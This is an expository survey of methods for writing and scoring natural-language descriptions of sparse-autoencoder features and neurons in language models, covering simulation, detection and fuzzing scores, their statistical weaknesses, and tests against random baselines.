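### Evidence from outputs

The pipeline described so far uses only the text that fires a feature. The earlier example of a feature that fires on business competition but pushes the output towards war came from Gur-Arieh and colleagues. They propose two ways to write descriptions based on how a feature changes the model's output.

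The first, VocabProj, needs no text at all. A language model ends with a matrix $W_U$ that turns its final internal state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. VocabProj applies this matrix directly to the feature's direction $v$, after the model's usual rescaling:

$$w = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(v)$$

The feature promotes the tokens with the highest entries in $w$ and suppresses those with the lowest. The explainer receives 50 of each and describes what they have in common. The second method, TokenChange, intervenes by setting the feature to a high activation on 32 random passages, then gives the explainer the tokens whose scores change most.

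Gur-Arieh and colleagues manually compared input-based descriptions with output-based ones from VocabProj for 100 features, using descriptions that had passed both their input and output tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41 percent of the features. For 23 percent, the output-based description was a more general version of the input-based one, and for another 23 percent the two described different but compatible aspects of the feature. For the remaining 13 percent, the descriptions had no clear relation. In most of their experiments, combining input and output evidence did better on both tests than any single method. Giving the explainer all the raw evidence generally worked best for predicting what activates a feature, while joining the finished descriptions worked best for predicting its effect on the output.

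Output evidence can also help find prompts that fire features that appear to be dead. The researchers took features that had never fired on the corpus used by Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features and their descriptions, and wrote prompts based on the tokens that each feature promotes or suppresses. These prompts fired 62 percent of the features from one family of SAEs but only 9 percent from another. Most of the successful prompts were the marker that opens a text followed by a single word. The method is limited because some features, such as one that tracks a token's position in a sentence, may not correspond to any words in the vocabulary.

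Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, write three descriptions for each feature: what fires it, what it promotes, and how the two are connected. Among 215 features whose input and output descriptions both passed their tests, 70.7 percent had different input and output meanings. Most of these differences are mild. For example, one feature fires on tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Kauai, and many readers would accept "tourism" as a label for both. Only 7 percent of the 215 had no established connection between input and output. One of these fires on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst". The 70.7 percent figure is a good reason to state whether a label describes a feature's input or its output, but it does not mean that 70.7 percent of input labels are wrong.

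### One phrase, several phrases or a formula

A single phrase describes a feature with several meanings poorly. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) reports a feature in GPT-2 XL that fires on quantities and time periods, on personal experiences or opinions, and on indefinite articles. A phrase that covered all of these would be too vague to be useful, so PRISM writes a separate description for each group of examples.

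*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives each feature a single description, written in a small formal language instead of free English. The language's basic terms stand for an exact string, all the forms of a word, or a category of meaning, and a writer can combine them or restrict them to a context. For example, a feature that fires on times such as "7 p.m." is described as the category "time" followed by the exact string "p.m.". In a study with 24 AI experts, one participant took an ordinary English description of this feature to mean any time in the evening and left out the "p.m." that makes it fire, while everyone who saw the formal description included it.

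The formulas were about as accurate as English descriptions and more repeatable. When the researchers drew new examples for the same feature, the explainer wrote an identical formula 33.6 percent of the time, while two standard English prompts produced identical descriptions 12.2 and 0 percent of the time. Formulas can still be wrong. For a feature that fires on the names of famous musicians, the category "musician" wrongly implies that the word "guitarist" would also fire it. For features with many unrelated meanings, the formula can become an incoherent list.

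### Explainers that test their descriptions

The standard explainer gets no feedback on whether its description was right. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests descriptions with an agent, a language model that works in several steps and chooses what to do next. The agent writes four candidate descriptions from the ten excerpts that activate a feature most strongly. It then writes new text to test each candidate, runs the text through the model being studied, and accepts, rejects or refines the candidate. For example, Neuronpedia described one feature as firing on negative contractions with "n't". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", got no activation, and narrowed the description to "can't".

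How much SAGE's descriptions improve on Neuronpedia's depends on the measure. At one layer of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, text written to fit Neuronpedia's descriptions activated the feature 12 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for SAGE's. Accuracy in predicting activations on existing text rose less, from 52 to 68 percent, and at one layer of another model it didn't improve at all. SAGE has an advantage on the first measure because it keeps descriptions whose test text activates the feature. The comparison also used only ten features per layer.

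A description can be too narrow even if the feature fires on every test text that matches it. If a feature fires on both "can't" and "cannot", the description "can't" will pass every such test. Good agents therefore also look for activations outside the description. Liu and colleagues have their agent write near misses that should not fire the feature, and *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) adds edge cases and adversarial cases.

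Another approach is to train the explainer. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) insert a feature's direction into the explainer's internal state and have it write several candidate descriptions. Another language model writes text to fit each one. The researchers then train the explainer to prefer the candidate whose text activated the feature most strongly over a plausible one whose text activated it less. Neuronpedia's default description of one feature mentioned coding syntax and web development, but text written from it did not activate the feature. The trained explainer identified the programming language Dart, and text written from its description activated the feature more strongly than any example in Neuronpedia's records.

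The reward for a candidate is the highest activation among its test texts, which brings back the bias towards the strongest examples. A description that names one strong trigger gets the full reward even if it omits everything else that activates the feature.

### How descriptions fail, and how often

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for diagnosing descriptions and applies it to all 16,384 features of one SAE, trained on Google's Gemma-2-9B. For each feature, the tool shows excerpts from across the activation range and descriptions by three explainers. Three interpretability researchers each used it in a separate session and sorted the features into five categories.

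| Category | What the researcher sees | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | The descriptions match the excerpts | 51% | 46% | 45% |
| No pattern | The excerpts have nothing evident in common | 43% | 45% | 46% |
| Missed surface pattern | The excerpts share a string or word form that the descriptions omit | 0.4% | 7.2% | 5.0% |
| Missed context | The excerpts share a topic or tone that the descriptions omit | 4.5% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
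| Arbitrary split | Two features divide one concept with no sensible boundary | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The percentages are much less certain than they look. Each researcher categorized only about 90 to 110 features by hand, and a classifier trained on those judgments sorted the rest. Kim and colleagues compared both kinds of judgment with a more careful review of 233 features, using a score from 0 to 1 that gives each category equal weight. The researchers' own judgments scored between 0.60 and 0.65, and the classifiers' between 0.23 and 0.29. The tool's default screening threshold also divides the features roughly evenly between adequate and inadequate descriptions, so the even split in the table may partly reflect that setting. All three researchers attributed most failures to the features rather than the explainers. This finding is more robust, and if they are right, a better explainer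 won't help much.

A tester can find a surface pattern that the description missed by replacing the exact word with a similar one. In the *SAEExplainer* tests, GPT-5 described a feature as firing on third-person verbs ending in "-s", but it didn't fire on a sentence full of such verbs because it fires on the word "Hates" in film titles. Keeping the words and changing their setting can reveal a missed context. Boggust and colleagues had a formula that specified only "days of the week", but the feature fired strongly when the day appeared in a full sentence and weakly on "Monday" alone.

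People can notice an arbitrary split between two features only by comparing them. A researcher using DECODE found a feature that fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own feature. The description of the "state" feature was accurate, but anyone who used the "sta" feature to find words with that prefix would miss "state", one of the most common.

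"No pattern" is the hardest verdict to confirm, because it may only mean that the researcher couldn't see one. DECODE has no category for features with several meanings. Kim and colleagues suggest that these features, and those best described by their outputs, may need to be separated from the truly noisy ones. Paulo and colleagues give an example of a feature best described by its output. Raising it makes the model produce words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. Before concluding that a feature has no pattern, it's worth grouping its excerpts by similarity and looking at the tokens it promotes.

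The order in which people read the evidence also matters. One researcher usually read a summary of the descriptions before the excerpts, and approved three descriptions after first rejecting them. Kim and colleagues attribute this to anchoring and recommend reading the excerpts first.

### Accurate descriptions that many features share

A description can pass all of these checks and still fail to distinguish its feature from others. McCann found only 235 distinct labels among the 722 human-annotated features discussed earlier. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features. Overall, 82.1 percent of features shared their label with at least one other, and more than 40 percent shared it with at least nine others.

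The paper measures the problem in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the number of candidates. Picking one feature out of $N$ takes $\log_2 N$ bits, which for 722 features is 9.50. If $n_a$ features have the label $a$, a reader who knows the label still needs $\log_2 n_a$ bits to find the right one. The information that a label supplies on average is therefore

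$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a = 9.50 - 2.85 = 6.65 \text{ bits}$$

The labels supply 70 percent of the information needed to identify a feature. The missing 2.85 bits leave as much uncertainty as a choice among about seven equally likely features. The label "plural nouns" accounts for nearly a third of the missing information because 101 of the 722 features share it ($(101/722) \times \log_2 101 \approx 0.93$ bits).

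Readers often know more than the label, such as which layer a feature belongs to. This helps, but it is not enough to identify the feature. The "plural nouns" features are spread across 18 places in two models, with between five and six candidates per place on average. Annotators had added notes to some of them, such as "algebra contexts" or "scientific contexts". Readers might have used those notes to tell the features apart, but a catalogue that stores only the short label leaves them out.

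It can be useful for features to share a label. Boggust and colleagues consider it an advantage that their formulas give the same description to two features in different layers that both fire on "Advertisement", because this makes redundant features easier to find. But shared labels are a problem when a paper says that a model uses "the plural-noun feature" for some task. With these labels, the evidence supports only the claim that the model uses one of the features called "plural nouns".

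A detection score can't reveal the problem, because its calculation doesn't use the activations of other features. If two features fire on the same test texts and have the same description, they must get the same score.

### Testing a description against similar features

McCann proposes a discrimination score that brings the other features in. For a feature $f$, the researcher first finds the $k$ features that are most similar to it, measured by the IoU of the texts that fire them. For each similar feature $g$, the researcher then draws pairs of texts: $t^+$ fires $f$ but not $g$, and $t^-$ fires $g$ but not $f$. A language model receives only the description of $f$ and estimates the probability $J$ that each text fires it. The score is the share of pairs in which the right text gets the higher estimate, averaged over the similar features:

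$$S_{\text{disc}}(f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g}\Pr\left[J(t^+) > J(t^-)\right]$$

Suppose $f$ fires on plural nouns in algebra and $g$ on plural nouns in biology. One pair might be "both polynomials have real roots" and "the enzymes break down starches". Given the description "plural nouns", the judge has no reason to prefer either text, so it will be right about half the time and the score will be about 0.5. Given "plural nouns in algebra", it can pick the right text every time. (The formula counts a tie as a failure, so a judge that gives both texts the same probability would push the score below 0.5 unless ties earn half a point.)

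McCann estimates that the score takes about 32 times as much computation as a detection score when it uses eight similar features and four pairs for each. The paper also suggests dividing the detection score by the number of features that share the label, which adds almost no computation. However, a small change in wording is enough to avoid this penalty. If a hundred features are labelled "plural nouns" and another is labelled "nouns in the plural", the last feature's score isn't reduced, even though the feature is no easier to identify.

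McCann proposes the discrimination score but gives no results from running it. The choice of similar features could change the scores, and nobody has tested how much. A low score may also be caused by the SAE rather than the description. If two features fire on almost the same texts, there may be few pairs to test and no description that separates them. The closest test that has been run is in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, where the texts that don't fire a feature include some that fire another feature with a similar direction.

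The evidence for shared labels is also narrow. People wrote all 722 labels, and the most common ones concern singular and plural forms, so the annotators evidently worked on many closely related features. A random sample might contain fewer shared labels. But 722 is a tiny fraction of the features in a large SAE, and giving each feature a distinct short label gets harder as the number of features grows.

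McCann expects labels written by language models to be worse. An explainer can word the same idea differently each time, so counting identical labels won't show whether he is right. He et al. instead compared the meanings of descriptions for 2,000 features in Llama-3.1-8B. Their collision rate, which rises when features with dissimilar directions have similar descriptions, was 15.9 percent for Neuronpedia's default descriptions, 6.7 percent for those written by Claude and 3.7 percent for the trained explainer's. The choice of explainer therefore makes a large difference to how often unrelated features get similar labels. These rates can't be compared with McCann's 82.1 percent, which counts exact matches and includes features that really are alike.

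## Checking the score given to a description

Feature catalogues often print a score beside each description, and most readers will trust a description scored 0.9 more than one scored 0.4. Whether that trust is justified depends on which texts the test used, what task the scorer performed on them, and which formula turned the answers into a score.

### Simulation scoring

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced simulation scoring at OpenAI. GPT-4 described each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL from the excerpts that activated it most. GPT-4 then acted as the scorer. It received the description and new excerpts of 64 tokens, and predicted an activation from 0 to 10 for every token. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations, over the tokens of all the excerpts together:

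$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the real activation on token $i$, $s_i$ is the predicted one, and a bar marks an average. Perfect predictions give 1, and predictions unrelated to the neuron give about 0.

A neuron might have activations of 0, 0, 0, 6, 0 and 0 on the six tokens "The summer of 2000 was warm". If the scorer predicts 0, 2, 0, 10, 0 and 0, the score is 0.98. Predicting 10 instead of 6 does not lower the score, because correlation does not depend on the scale of the numbers. The score is below 1 only because the scorer predicted 2 for "summer".

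A random excerpt usually contains nothing that activates a given neuron, so Bills and colleagues scored descriptions in two ways. One used five random excerpts, and the other used five random excerpts plus the five that activated the neuron most strongly, as summarised in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026). The second method, called top-and-random sampling, became standard because it gives a steadier score from few excerpts. Paulo and colleagues point out that it also biases the score towards strong activations.

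Most of the descriptions scored badly. The average was 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), and scores fell in the later layers. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, which is about a third of one percent, and that most of these neurons were not very interesting. GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did, and the method worked poorly on larger models. OpenAI also warned that a high-scoring description could still fail badly on unfamiliar kinds of text, since it describes only a correlation. (Accounts of the set-up differ. The explainer saw the five strongest of 60,000 excerpts according to Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, who worked from OpenAI's code. The course notes by Atkinson and Feucht give 20 of 50,000.)

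Those low averages are now mainly of historical interest, because SAE features score much better than neurons. Van der Ben and colleagues found average simulation scores between 0.57 and 0.71, depending on the corpus, for an SAE on the small model Pythia-160M.

### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the scorer has to make a prediction for every token. In 2024 EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models and tools, proposed two tests that need less compute, which Paulo and colleagues developed further. Both treat a description as a classifier that sorts text by whether it activates the feature.

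Detection is the test described earlier, in which the scorer picks out the excerpts that fire the feature. Boggust and colleagues, who follow Neuronpedia's version, use 50 excerpts that fire it, spread over ten bands of activation strength, and 50 random ones. In fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the scorer judges whether those tokens fire the feature. For the wrong examples, a program marks tokens that don't fire it. Researchers usually report either balanced accuracy or AUC. Balanced accuracy is the average of the scorer's accuracy on the firing examples and its accuracy on the others. AUC is the chance that a firing example gets a higher rating than one that doesn't fire.

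With Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, Paulo and colleagues put the cost of scoring 100,000 features at $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing and about $3,600 for the cheapest kind of simulation. This kind of simulation needs the scorer's token probabilities, which the makers of the leading closed models didn't provide. Simulating one token at a time avoids the problem but costs about $18,700.

The two tests miss different mistakes. Detection doesn't require the scorer to find the right token, so a description can pass by naming the general topic of the excerpts. Fuzzing rewards a description that names the right tokens, even if it leaves out the context they need. EleutherAI's example is a feature that fires on "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, yet it will do well on fuzzing if the wrong examples have marks on unrelated words. Paulo and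 colleagues therefore recommend using both. (Fuzzing had a poor start. In EleutherAI's first experiments, the scorer failed almost completely to recognise wrongly marked examples, even though the program had placed the marks at random.)

Detection can in principle measure both precision and recall, as Paulo and colleagues say, because the test includes excerpts on which the feature doesn't fire. But it measures precision very weakly. They estimate that a typical SAE feature fires on less than 0.01 percent of contexts. Suppose that a feature fires on 100 excerpts in a million, and that its description fits 90 of those and 1 percent of the others. The expected balanced accuracy is high, at 0.945, but precision is below 1 percent because the description also fits 9,999 excerpts on which the feature doesn't fire. A test with 50 random excerpts would include an average of only 0.5 of these false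 positives.

### A high score for a wrong description

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, use a simple case to show how the same thing happens in simulation scoring. A description says that a neuron fires on "2000 and 2001", but it really fires only on "2000". The strongest excerpts all contain "2000", so the scorer predicts them correctly. The mistake comes to light only if some excerpt contains "2001". If 0.1 percent of the corpus does, the chance that five random excerpts include at least one is

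$$1-(1-0.001)^5 \approx 0.005$$

or 0.5 percent. Otherwise the description can get a perfect score. (The calculation leaves out the five strongest excerpts. Text about 2000 may well mention 2001 too, so the real chance is probably higher.) To have a 95 percent chance of catching the mistake with random excerpts alone, a researcher would need about 3,000 of them.

This error comes more from the sampling than from correlation. If the two years are equally common in the corpus, the description has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. For rare yes-or-no events, correlation is close to $\sqrt{\text{precision} \times \text{recall}}$, so the score over the whole corpus would be about 0.71. Testing on five top and five random excerpts raises the score to 1.

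Huang and colleagues then measured how often high-scoring descriptions are wrong. They randomly sampled 300 neurons whose descriptions Bills and colleagues had scored at 0.8 or more. To test precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each description, put each one into a sentence, and checked whether the neuron fired on it. To test recall, they searched a large corpus for text that fired the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fit the description. They checked the material by hand and found that over 95 percent of the sentences were valid.

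Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. A common way to combine the two is the F1 score, their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The average F1 was 0.56, against zero when the researchers paired descriptions with neurons at random. The descriptions were therefore related to their neurons, but about a third of the inputs that fit a description didn't fire its neuron, and half of the inputs that fired a neuron didn't fit its description. One neuron with the description "reflexive pronouns" fired on "themselves" but not on "herself". Another, described as firing on four-digit years, fired on 1959 but not on 2003.

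Among these 300 neurons, the correlation between the F1 score and the simulation score was −0.1. This is weaker evidence against simulation scores than it looks, because all the neurons had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation within such a narrow range is often weak even when a measure is informative over its full range. The result does undermine the idea that a description scoring 0.95 is safer to rely on than one scoring 0.8.

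Huang and colleagues also counted any activation above zero as firing, whereas OpenAI had said only that a score of 0.8 means the description accounts for most of a neuron's strongest activity. Such a description can still miss many weak activations, so the recall of 0.50 is partly due to the low threshold. The threshold doesn't explain why precision was only 0.64, because it raised precision by counting even faint responses as successes.

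### Two tests for the formula

Oikarinen and colleagues devised two tests of whether a scoring formula can detect a description that is too narrow or too broad. Both start with labels that match a unit well, damage them, and check whether the score falls. The missing-labels test deletes half of a concept's labels at random. The extra-labels test imitates a description that is too broad by adding false labels at random until the concept has twice as many labels. A formula passes if its score falls noticeably for more than 90 percent of units, both in real networks and among simulated units that match their concept perfectly.

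Simple arithmetic shows why some formulas fail. Suppose a unit fires on one input in 1,000 and its labels match it exactly, so every formula initially gives a score of 1. The damage then changes the scores as follows. Top-and-random sampling uses 25 strongly activating inputs and 25 random ones.

| Formula | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.50 |
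| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation on all inputs | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Correlation with top-and-random sampling | 0.58 | usually 1.00 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 0.9995 |

Of the 18 formulas that Oikarinen and colleagues tested, five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and AUPRC. Cosine similarity is like correlation without subtracting the averages. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, combines the results at every firing threshold. Correlation fails with top-and-random sampling. On real units with extra labels, the correlation score fell only 60 percent of the time, because the sample almost never includes the inputs with false labels. This agrees with what Huang and colleagues found, and Oikarinen and colleagues offer it as the explanation for the low F1 scores in that study.

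Balanced accuracy and AUC also failed the extra-labels test, with scores dropping for only 54 and 59 percent of real units, respectively. Both formulas divide the false alarms by the huge number of inputs that don't fire the unit, so a description can cover twice as much text as it should with almost no drop in score. Detection scores usually use these formulas, so they have this problem as well as simulation scores.

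The team also tested the formulas on units whose concept they already knew, such as the final neurons of an image classifier, which each stand for one class. They measured how well each formula ranked the correct descriptions above the wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Correlation scored highest, at 0.88, but its score was only 0.66 with top-and-random sampling, about the same as recall alone.

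Passing both tests is a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity passed, but it is very sensitive to a unit's average activation. The tests also began with correct labels, and a good formula can't correct a score if the scorer misunderstood the description.

### Points that a scorer could get without the description

A test can also reveal its own answers. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found several rules that could score well on existing tests without using the description.

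Chen, for example, examined 1,001 of Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests, covering 500 features of an SAE trained on GPT-2 small. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the code of the program that made them. Excerpts that fire the feature had 1.9 marked tokens on average, and the others had 3.6. Within each test, all the excerpts that don't fire the feature have the same number of marks. A rule that was given this number and answered "no" whenever an excerpt had that many marks had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions. A rule that used only the marks, without being given the number, still beat the language models on 500 other features, by 0.902 to 0.844.

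A token's position can predict its activation just as well. Neuronpedia's stored excerpts are 17 tokens long, and in 91.3 percent of those that activate the feature, the middle token has the strongest activation. Predicting 1 for that token and 0 for the others gives an average simulation score of 0.732, well above the scores of most descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons. When Chen cut new excerpts at random places, the same prediction scored 0.003.

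Top-and-random sampling lets a scorer earn points for recognising the right excerpts even if it can't find the right tokens in them. Chen splits the simulation score into two parts:

$$r = \sqrt{(1-B)(1-\hat B)}\;r_w + \sqrt{B\hat B}\;r_b$$

The number $r_w$ measures how well the predictions match the variation within each excerpt, and $r_b$ measures how well they match the differences between the excerpts' averages. $B$ is the share of the variation in the real activations that lies between excerpts, and $\hat B$ is the same share for the predictions. If a scorer gives every token in an excerpt the same value, $\hat B$ is 1 and the first part of the formula disappears, so the score can't exceed $\sqrt{B}$. For 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons, that ceiling averaged 0.288, while GPT-4's predictions scored 0.160. No real scorer knows the excerpts' true averages, so this gap doesn't show that GPT-4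 predicted badly. But the ceiling does show that a scorer can get 0.2 or 0.3 on such excerpts without picking out a single correct token.

Language models may not exploit these clues. When Chen gave the two kinds of fuzzing excerpt equal numbers of marks, the average score from Llama 3.1 70B changed by only 0.001, so that model was probably not counting them. Chen also found no proof that the clues had put features in the wrong order. The finding does affect how to judge the size of a score, since 0.84 is less impressive when counting marks gets 0.97.

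Shuffling the descriptions among the features and rerunning the test is an easy way to check that a score depends on the description. On the excerpts cut at random places, a commercial model called Jev scored 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The first score is lower than many published ones, but nearly all of it depends on the description.

### New text and near misses

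Random text is a poor test of whether a description is too broad, because hardly any of it fits the description. Researchers can instead write text that should activate the feature, or look for text that resembles the concept but should not activate the feature.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) took the first approach in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. A feature's sensitivity is the share of new texts that fire it, when those texts are similar to ones already known to fire it. This equals the precision that a perfect description would have. For each feature, the researchers gave a language model 15 excerpts that fire it, asked for ten similar ones, and ran these through the SAE. They deliberately left out the description because, when text written from a description fails to fire a feature, either the description or the feature may be at fault. Without a description, a failure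 can only be due to the feature, provided that the new text really is similar.

They applied this to an SAE with about a million features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 features with a description score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. In a blind check, people rated 79 percent of the new texts that had failed to fire a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 percent of the new texts that did fire it. Poorly written texts therefore explain few of the failures.

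About 6 percent of well-scored features therefore miss at least half of the text they should catch. That rate is fairly low, but it may be higher for features in general. The researchers kept only 2,061 of the 10,000 features they sampled, excluding rare features and those that stopped firing on shortened excerpts. They acknowledge that this may favour simple features. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger SAEs.

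One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption, in which a specific feature fires instead of a general one on some inputs that fit both. The "state" feature apparently replaced the feature for words beginning with "sta" in this way. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes absorption to the sparsity penalty, which is lower when one feature is active than when two are. An explainer given only words on which the general feature fires has no information about the exceptions.

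Testing a description on text written from it is also useful, because readers will rely on the description. EleutherAI had a language model write ten examples for each of 300 descriptions, and for a significant fraction of the descriptions, the text didn't activate the feature. However, this kind of test favours narrow descriptions, as the example of "can't" and "cannot" showed.

Near misses, or hard negatives, test for the opposite fault, a description that is too broad. For the "stop" feature, a random excerpt is unlikely to contain the word, so the description "the word 'stop'" passes. An excerpt about a bus stop would expose the mistake. EleutherAI suggested finding such excerpts automatically by looking for text that activates a feature with a similar direction but not the feature being tested.

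*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* follows this suggestion. It tests each description on up to 50 excerpts that activate the feature, 50 random ones that don't, and up to 50 near misses. It reports the results for random text and near misses separately. This matters because an average of the two could hide a total failure on the near misses. The excerpts used to write a description also come from different articles than those used to test it, so a description can't score well just by repeating a phrase from the text it was based on.

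### Whether a second run gives the same score

Van der Ben and colleagues, whose comparison of corpora came up earlier, also tested what happens to a feature's score when other parts of the procedure change. They use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which compares the real differences between features with the changes in each feature's own score:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

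An ICC near 1 means that features keep their scores from one run to the next, and an ICC near 0 means that a feature's score on one run barely predicts its score on another. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. Each cell gives the figure for Pythia-160M first, then the figure for the larger model, Apertus-8B.

| What changed between runs | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of excerpts | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
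| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Simulation and detection scores hardly change when a description is paraphrased, as they should. But drawing new excerpts from the same corpus changes the ranking of features almost completely. The ten or twenty features with the best simulation or detection scores on one draw had no reliable overlap with the best on another. A feature chosen for study because it scored 0.95 may have scored that high only by chance.

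The choice of SAE design affected scores much less than the random draw did. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the draw accounted for 59 percent of the variation in scores and the type of SAE for less than 7 percent. A paper that claims its SAE is more interpretable because its features score slightly higher needs to show that they still score higher with a new draw.

Fuzzing is the hardest of the three to judge. Van der Ben and colleagues call it unreliable under every change they tried, yet Paulo and colleagues found that it agreed with human ratings better than any other score, with a rank correlation of 0.69. These results can't both hold for the same test on the same features, because a measure with an ICC of 0.35 can rarely have a correlation above about 0.6 with any other measure. Paulo and colleagues presumably used steadier fuzzing tests or more varied features. Chen's work shows that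 much depends on where the program puts the marks, so a fuzzing score is hard to interpret without those details.

### When the scorer shares the explainer's mistakes

Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 as both explainer and scorer, EleutherAI mostly used Llama 3 70B as both, and van der Ben and colleagues used Gemini Flash as both in most of their experiments. Oikarinen and Weng (2024) argue in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* that the explainer and scorer should be different models. A scorer that shares the explainer's misunderstanding of a concept could make the right predictions from a wrong description. For example, a model that wrongly counts "mine" and "yours" as reflexive pronouns might use "reflexive pronouns" to describe a feature that fires on those words. The same model would score the description highly, but it would mislead a person who knew the grammar. In the extreme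 case, an explainer could write in a code that only a similar model can interpret.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* guards against this by having models from two companies, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Mistral Small, test each other's descriptions. This is sensible, but two models trained on much the same web text may make the same mistakes. The choice of scorer seems to matter more for some tests than for others. Paulo and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave similar ranges of detection and fuzzing scores to the same descriptions, but that Claude gave higher simulation scores.

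Comparing scorers with people is the more direct check. Atkinson and Feucht report that Bills and colleagues confirmed that people preferred the descriptions that scored well, which counts against a secret code. Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 descriptions on a four-point scale, using about 700 excerpts in all. The rank correlation between these ratings and the scores was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. *RouterInterp* (2026), which describes the text that a language model sends to each of its specialised sub-networks, had two people do the same yes-or-no task as its scorer. The scorer agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other.

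This is good evidence that language models can apply a description much as people do, but weaker evidence that the descriptions are right, because people can be too generous. Lee and colleagues had five members of their team rate GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons from 1 to 5 while looking at the neurons' activations. Descriptions written with OpenAI's original prompt averaged 4.37. For neurons chosen in the same way, descriptions from the same prompt had an average simulation score of only 0.23. A weaker model did the scoring, which may have lowered that figure. But the raters could also easily see that a description fitted the obvious examples, and had little reason to search for words that fitted the description but did not activate the neuron.

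The human ratings that Paulo and colleagues collected have the same limitation, because their scale measures only how well a description fits the excerpt the rater sees.

### Which scores to ask for

Precision and recall are more useful reported separately than combined into a single score. Recall should be measured on excerpts from the whole range of activation strength. Precision should be tested on near misses and on new text written from the description, because a description that is too broad can pass a test on random text. If a paper gives only a combined score, correlation, F1, IoU and AUPRC are the safer choices, provided that the researchers sampled inputs at random or corrected for including extra examples on which the feature fires. Random sampling requires a very large sample for a feature that fires once in 10,000 excerpts.

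The number of test texts limits how much a perfect score can show. If a description produces no errors on 50 near misses, its true error rate on such text could still be about 6 percent. With only ten near misses, it could be about 26 percent.

Researchers should compare any of these scores with the score from shuffled descriptions and the score of the best rule that ignores descriptions, using the same excerpts for all three. They should also report the range over several random draws and use a scorer from a different model family than the explainer. A person should check some of the scorer's answers, including some about near misses, where mistakes are most likely.

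Few public catalogues provide all this. A detection score from a single draw can still help a researcher decide which of a million descriptions to read first. Before citing a description as evidence, the researcher can write 20 sentences that fit it and 20 that almost fit but don't, then check which ones activate the feature.

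## Comparing scores with those of random models and random features

A label can score well because of patterns in the text or quirks of the test, even if the model has learned nothing that corresponds to it. To check for this, researchers replace the model's trained weights with random numbers and repeat the analysis. If a high score is evidence that the label captures something the model learned, the score should be lower with random weights.

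*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that "predicted" the emotions in the photographs, because it didn't correct for the many comparisons it made. The paper proposes a formal version of this check for neural networks.

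### The null test

The researcher picks a number $T$ that measures how well an explanation fits, such as an average description score, and computes it for the trained model. The researcher then makes $B$ randomized copies of the model, runs the whole method again on each, and records the results $T_1, \dots, T_B$. The p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B+1}$$

This p-value is roughly the share of randomized models that do at least as well as the trained one. With 20 randomized models, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048. With only one, it is 0.5, so a single randomized model can reveal a problem with a method but can't provide enough evidence to validate it.

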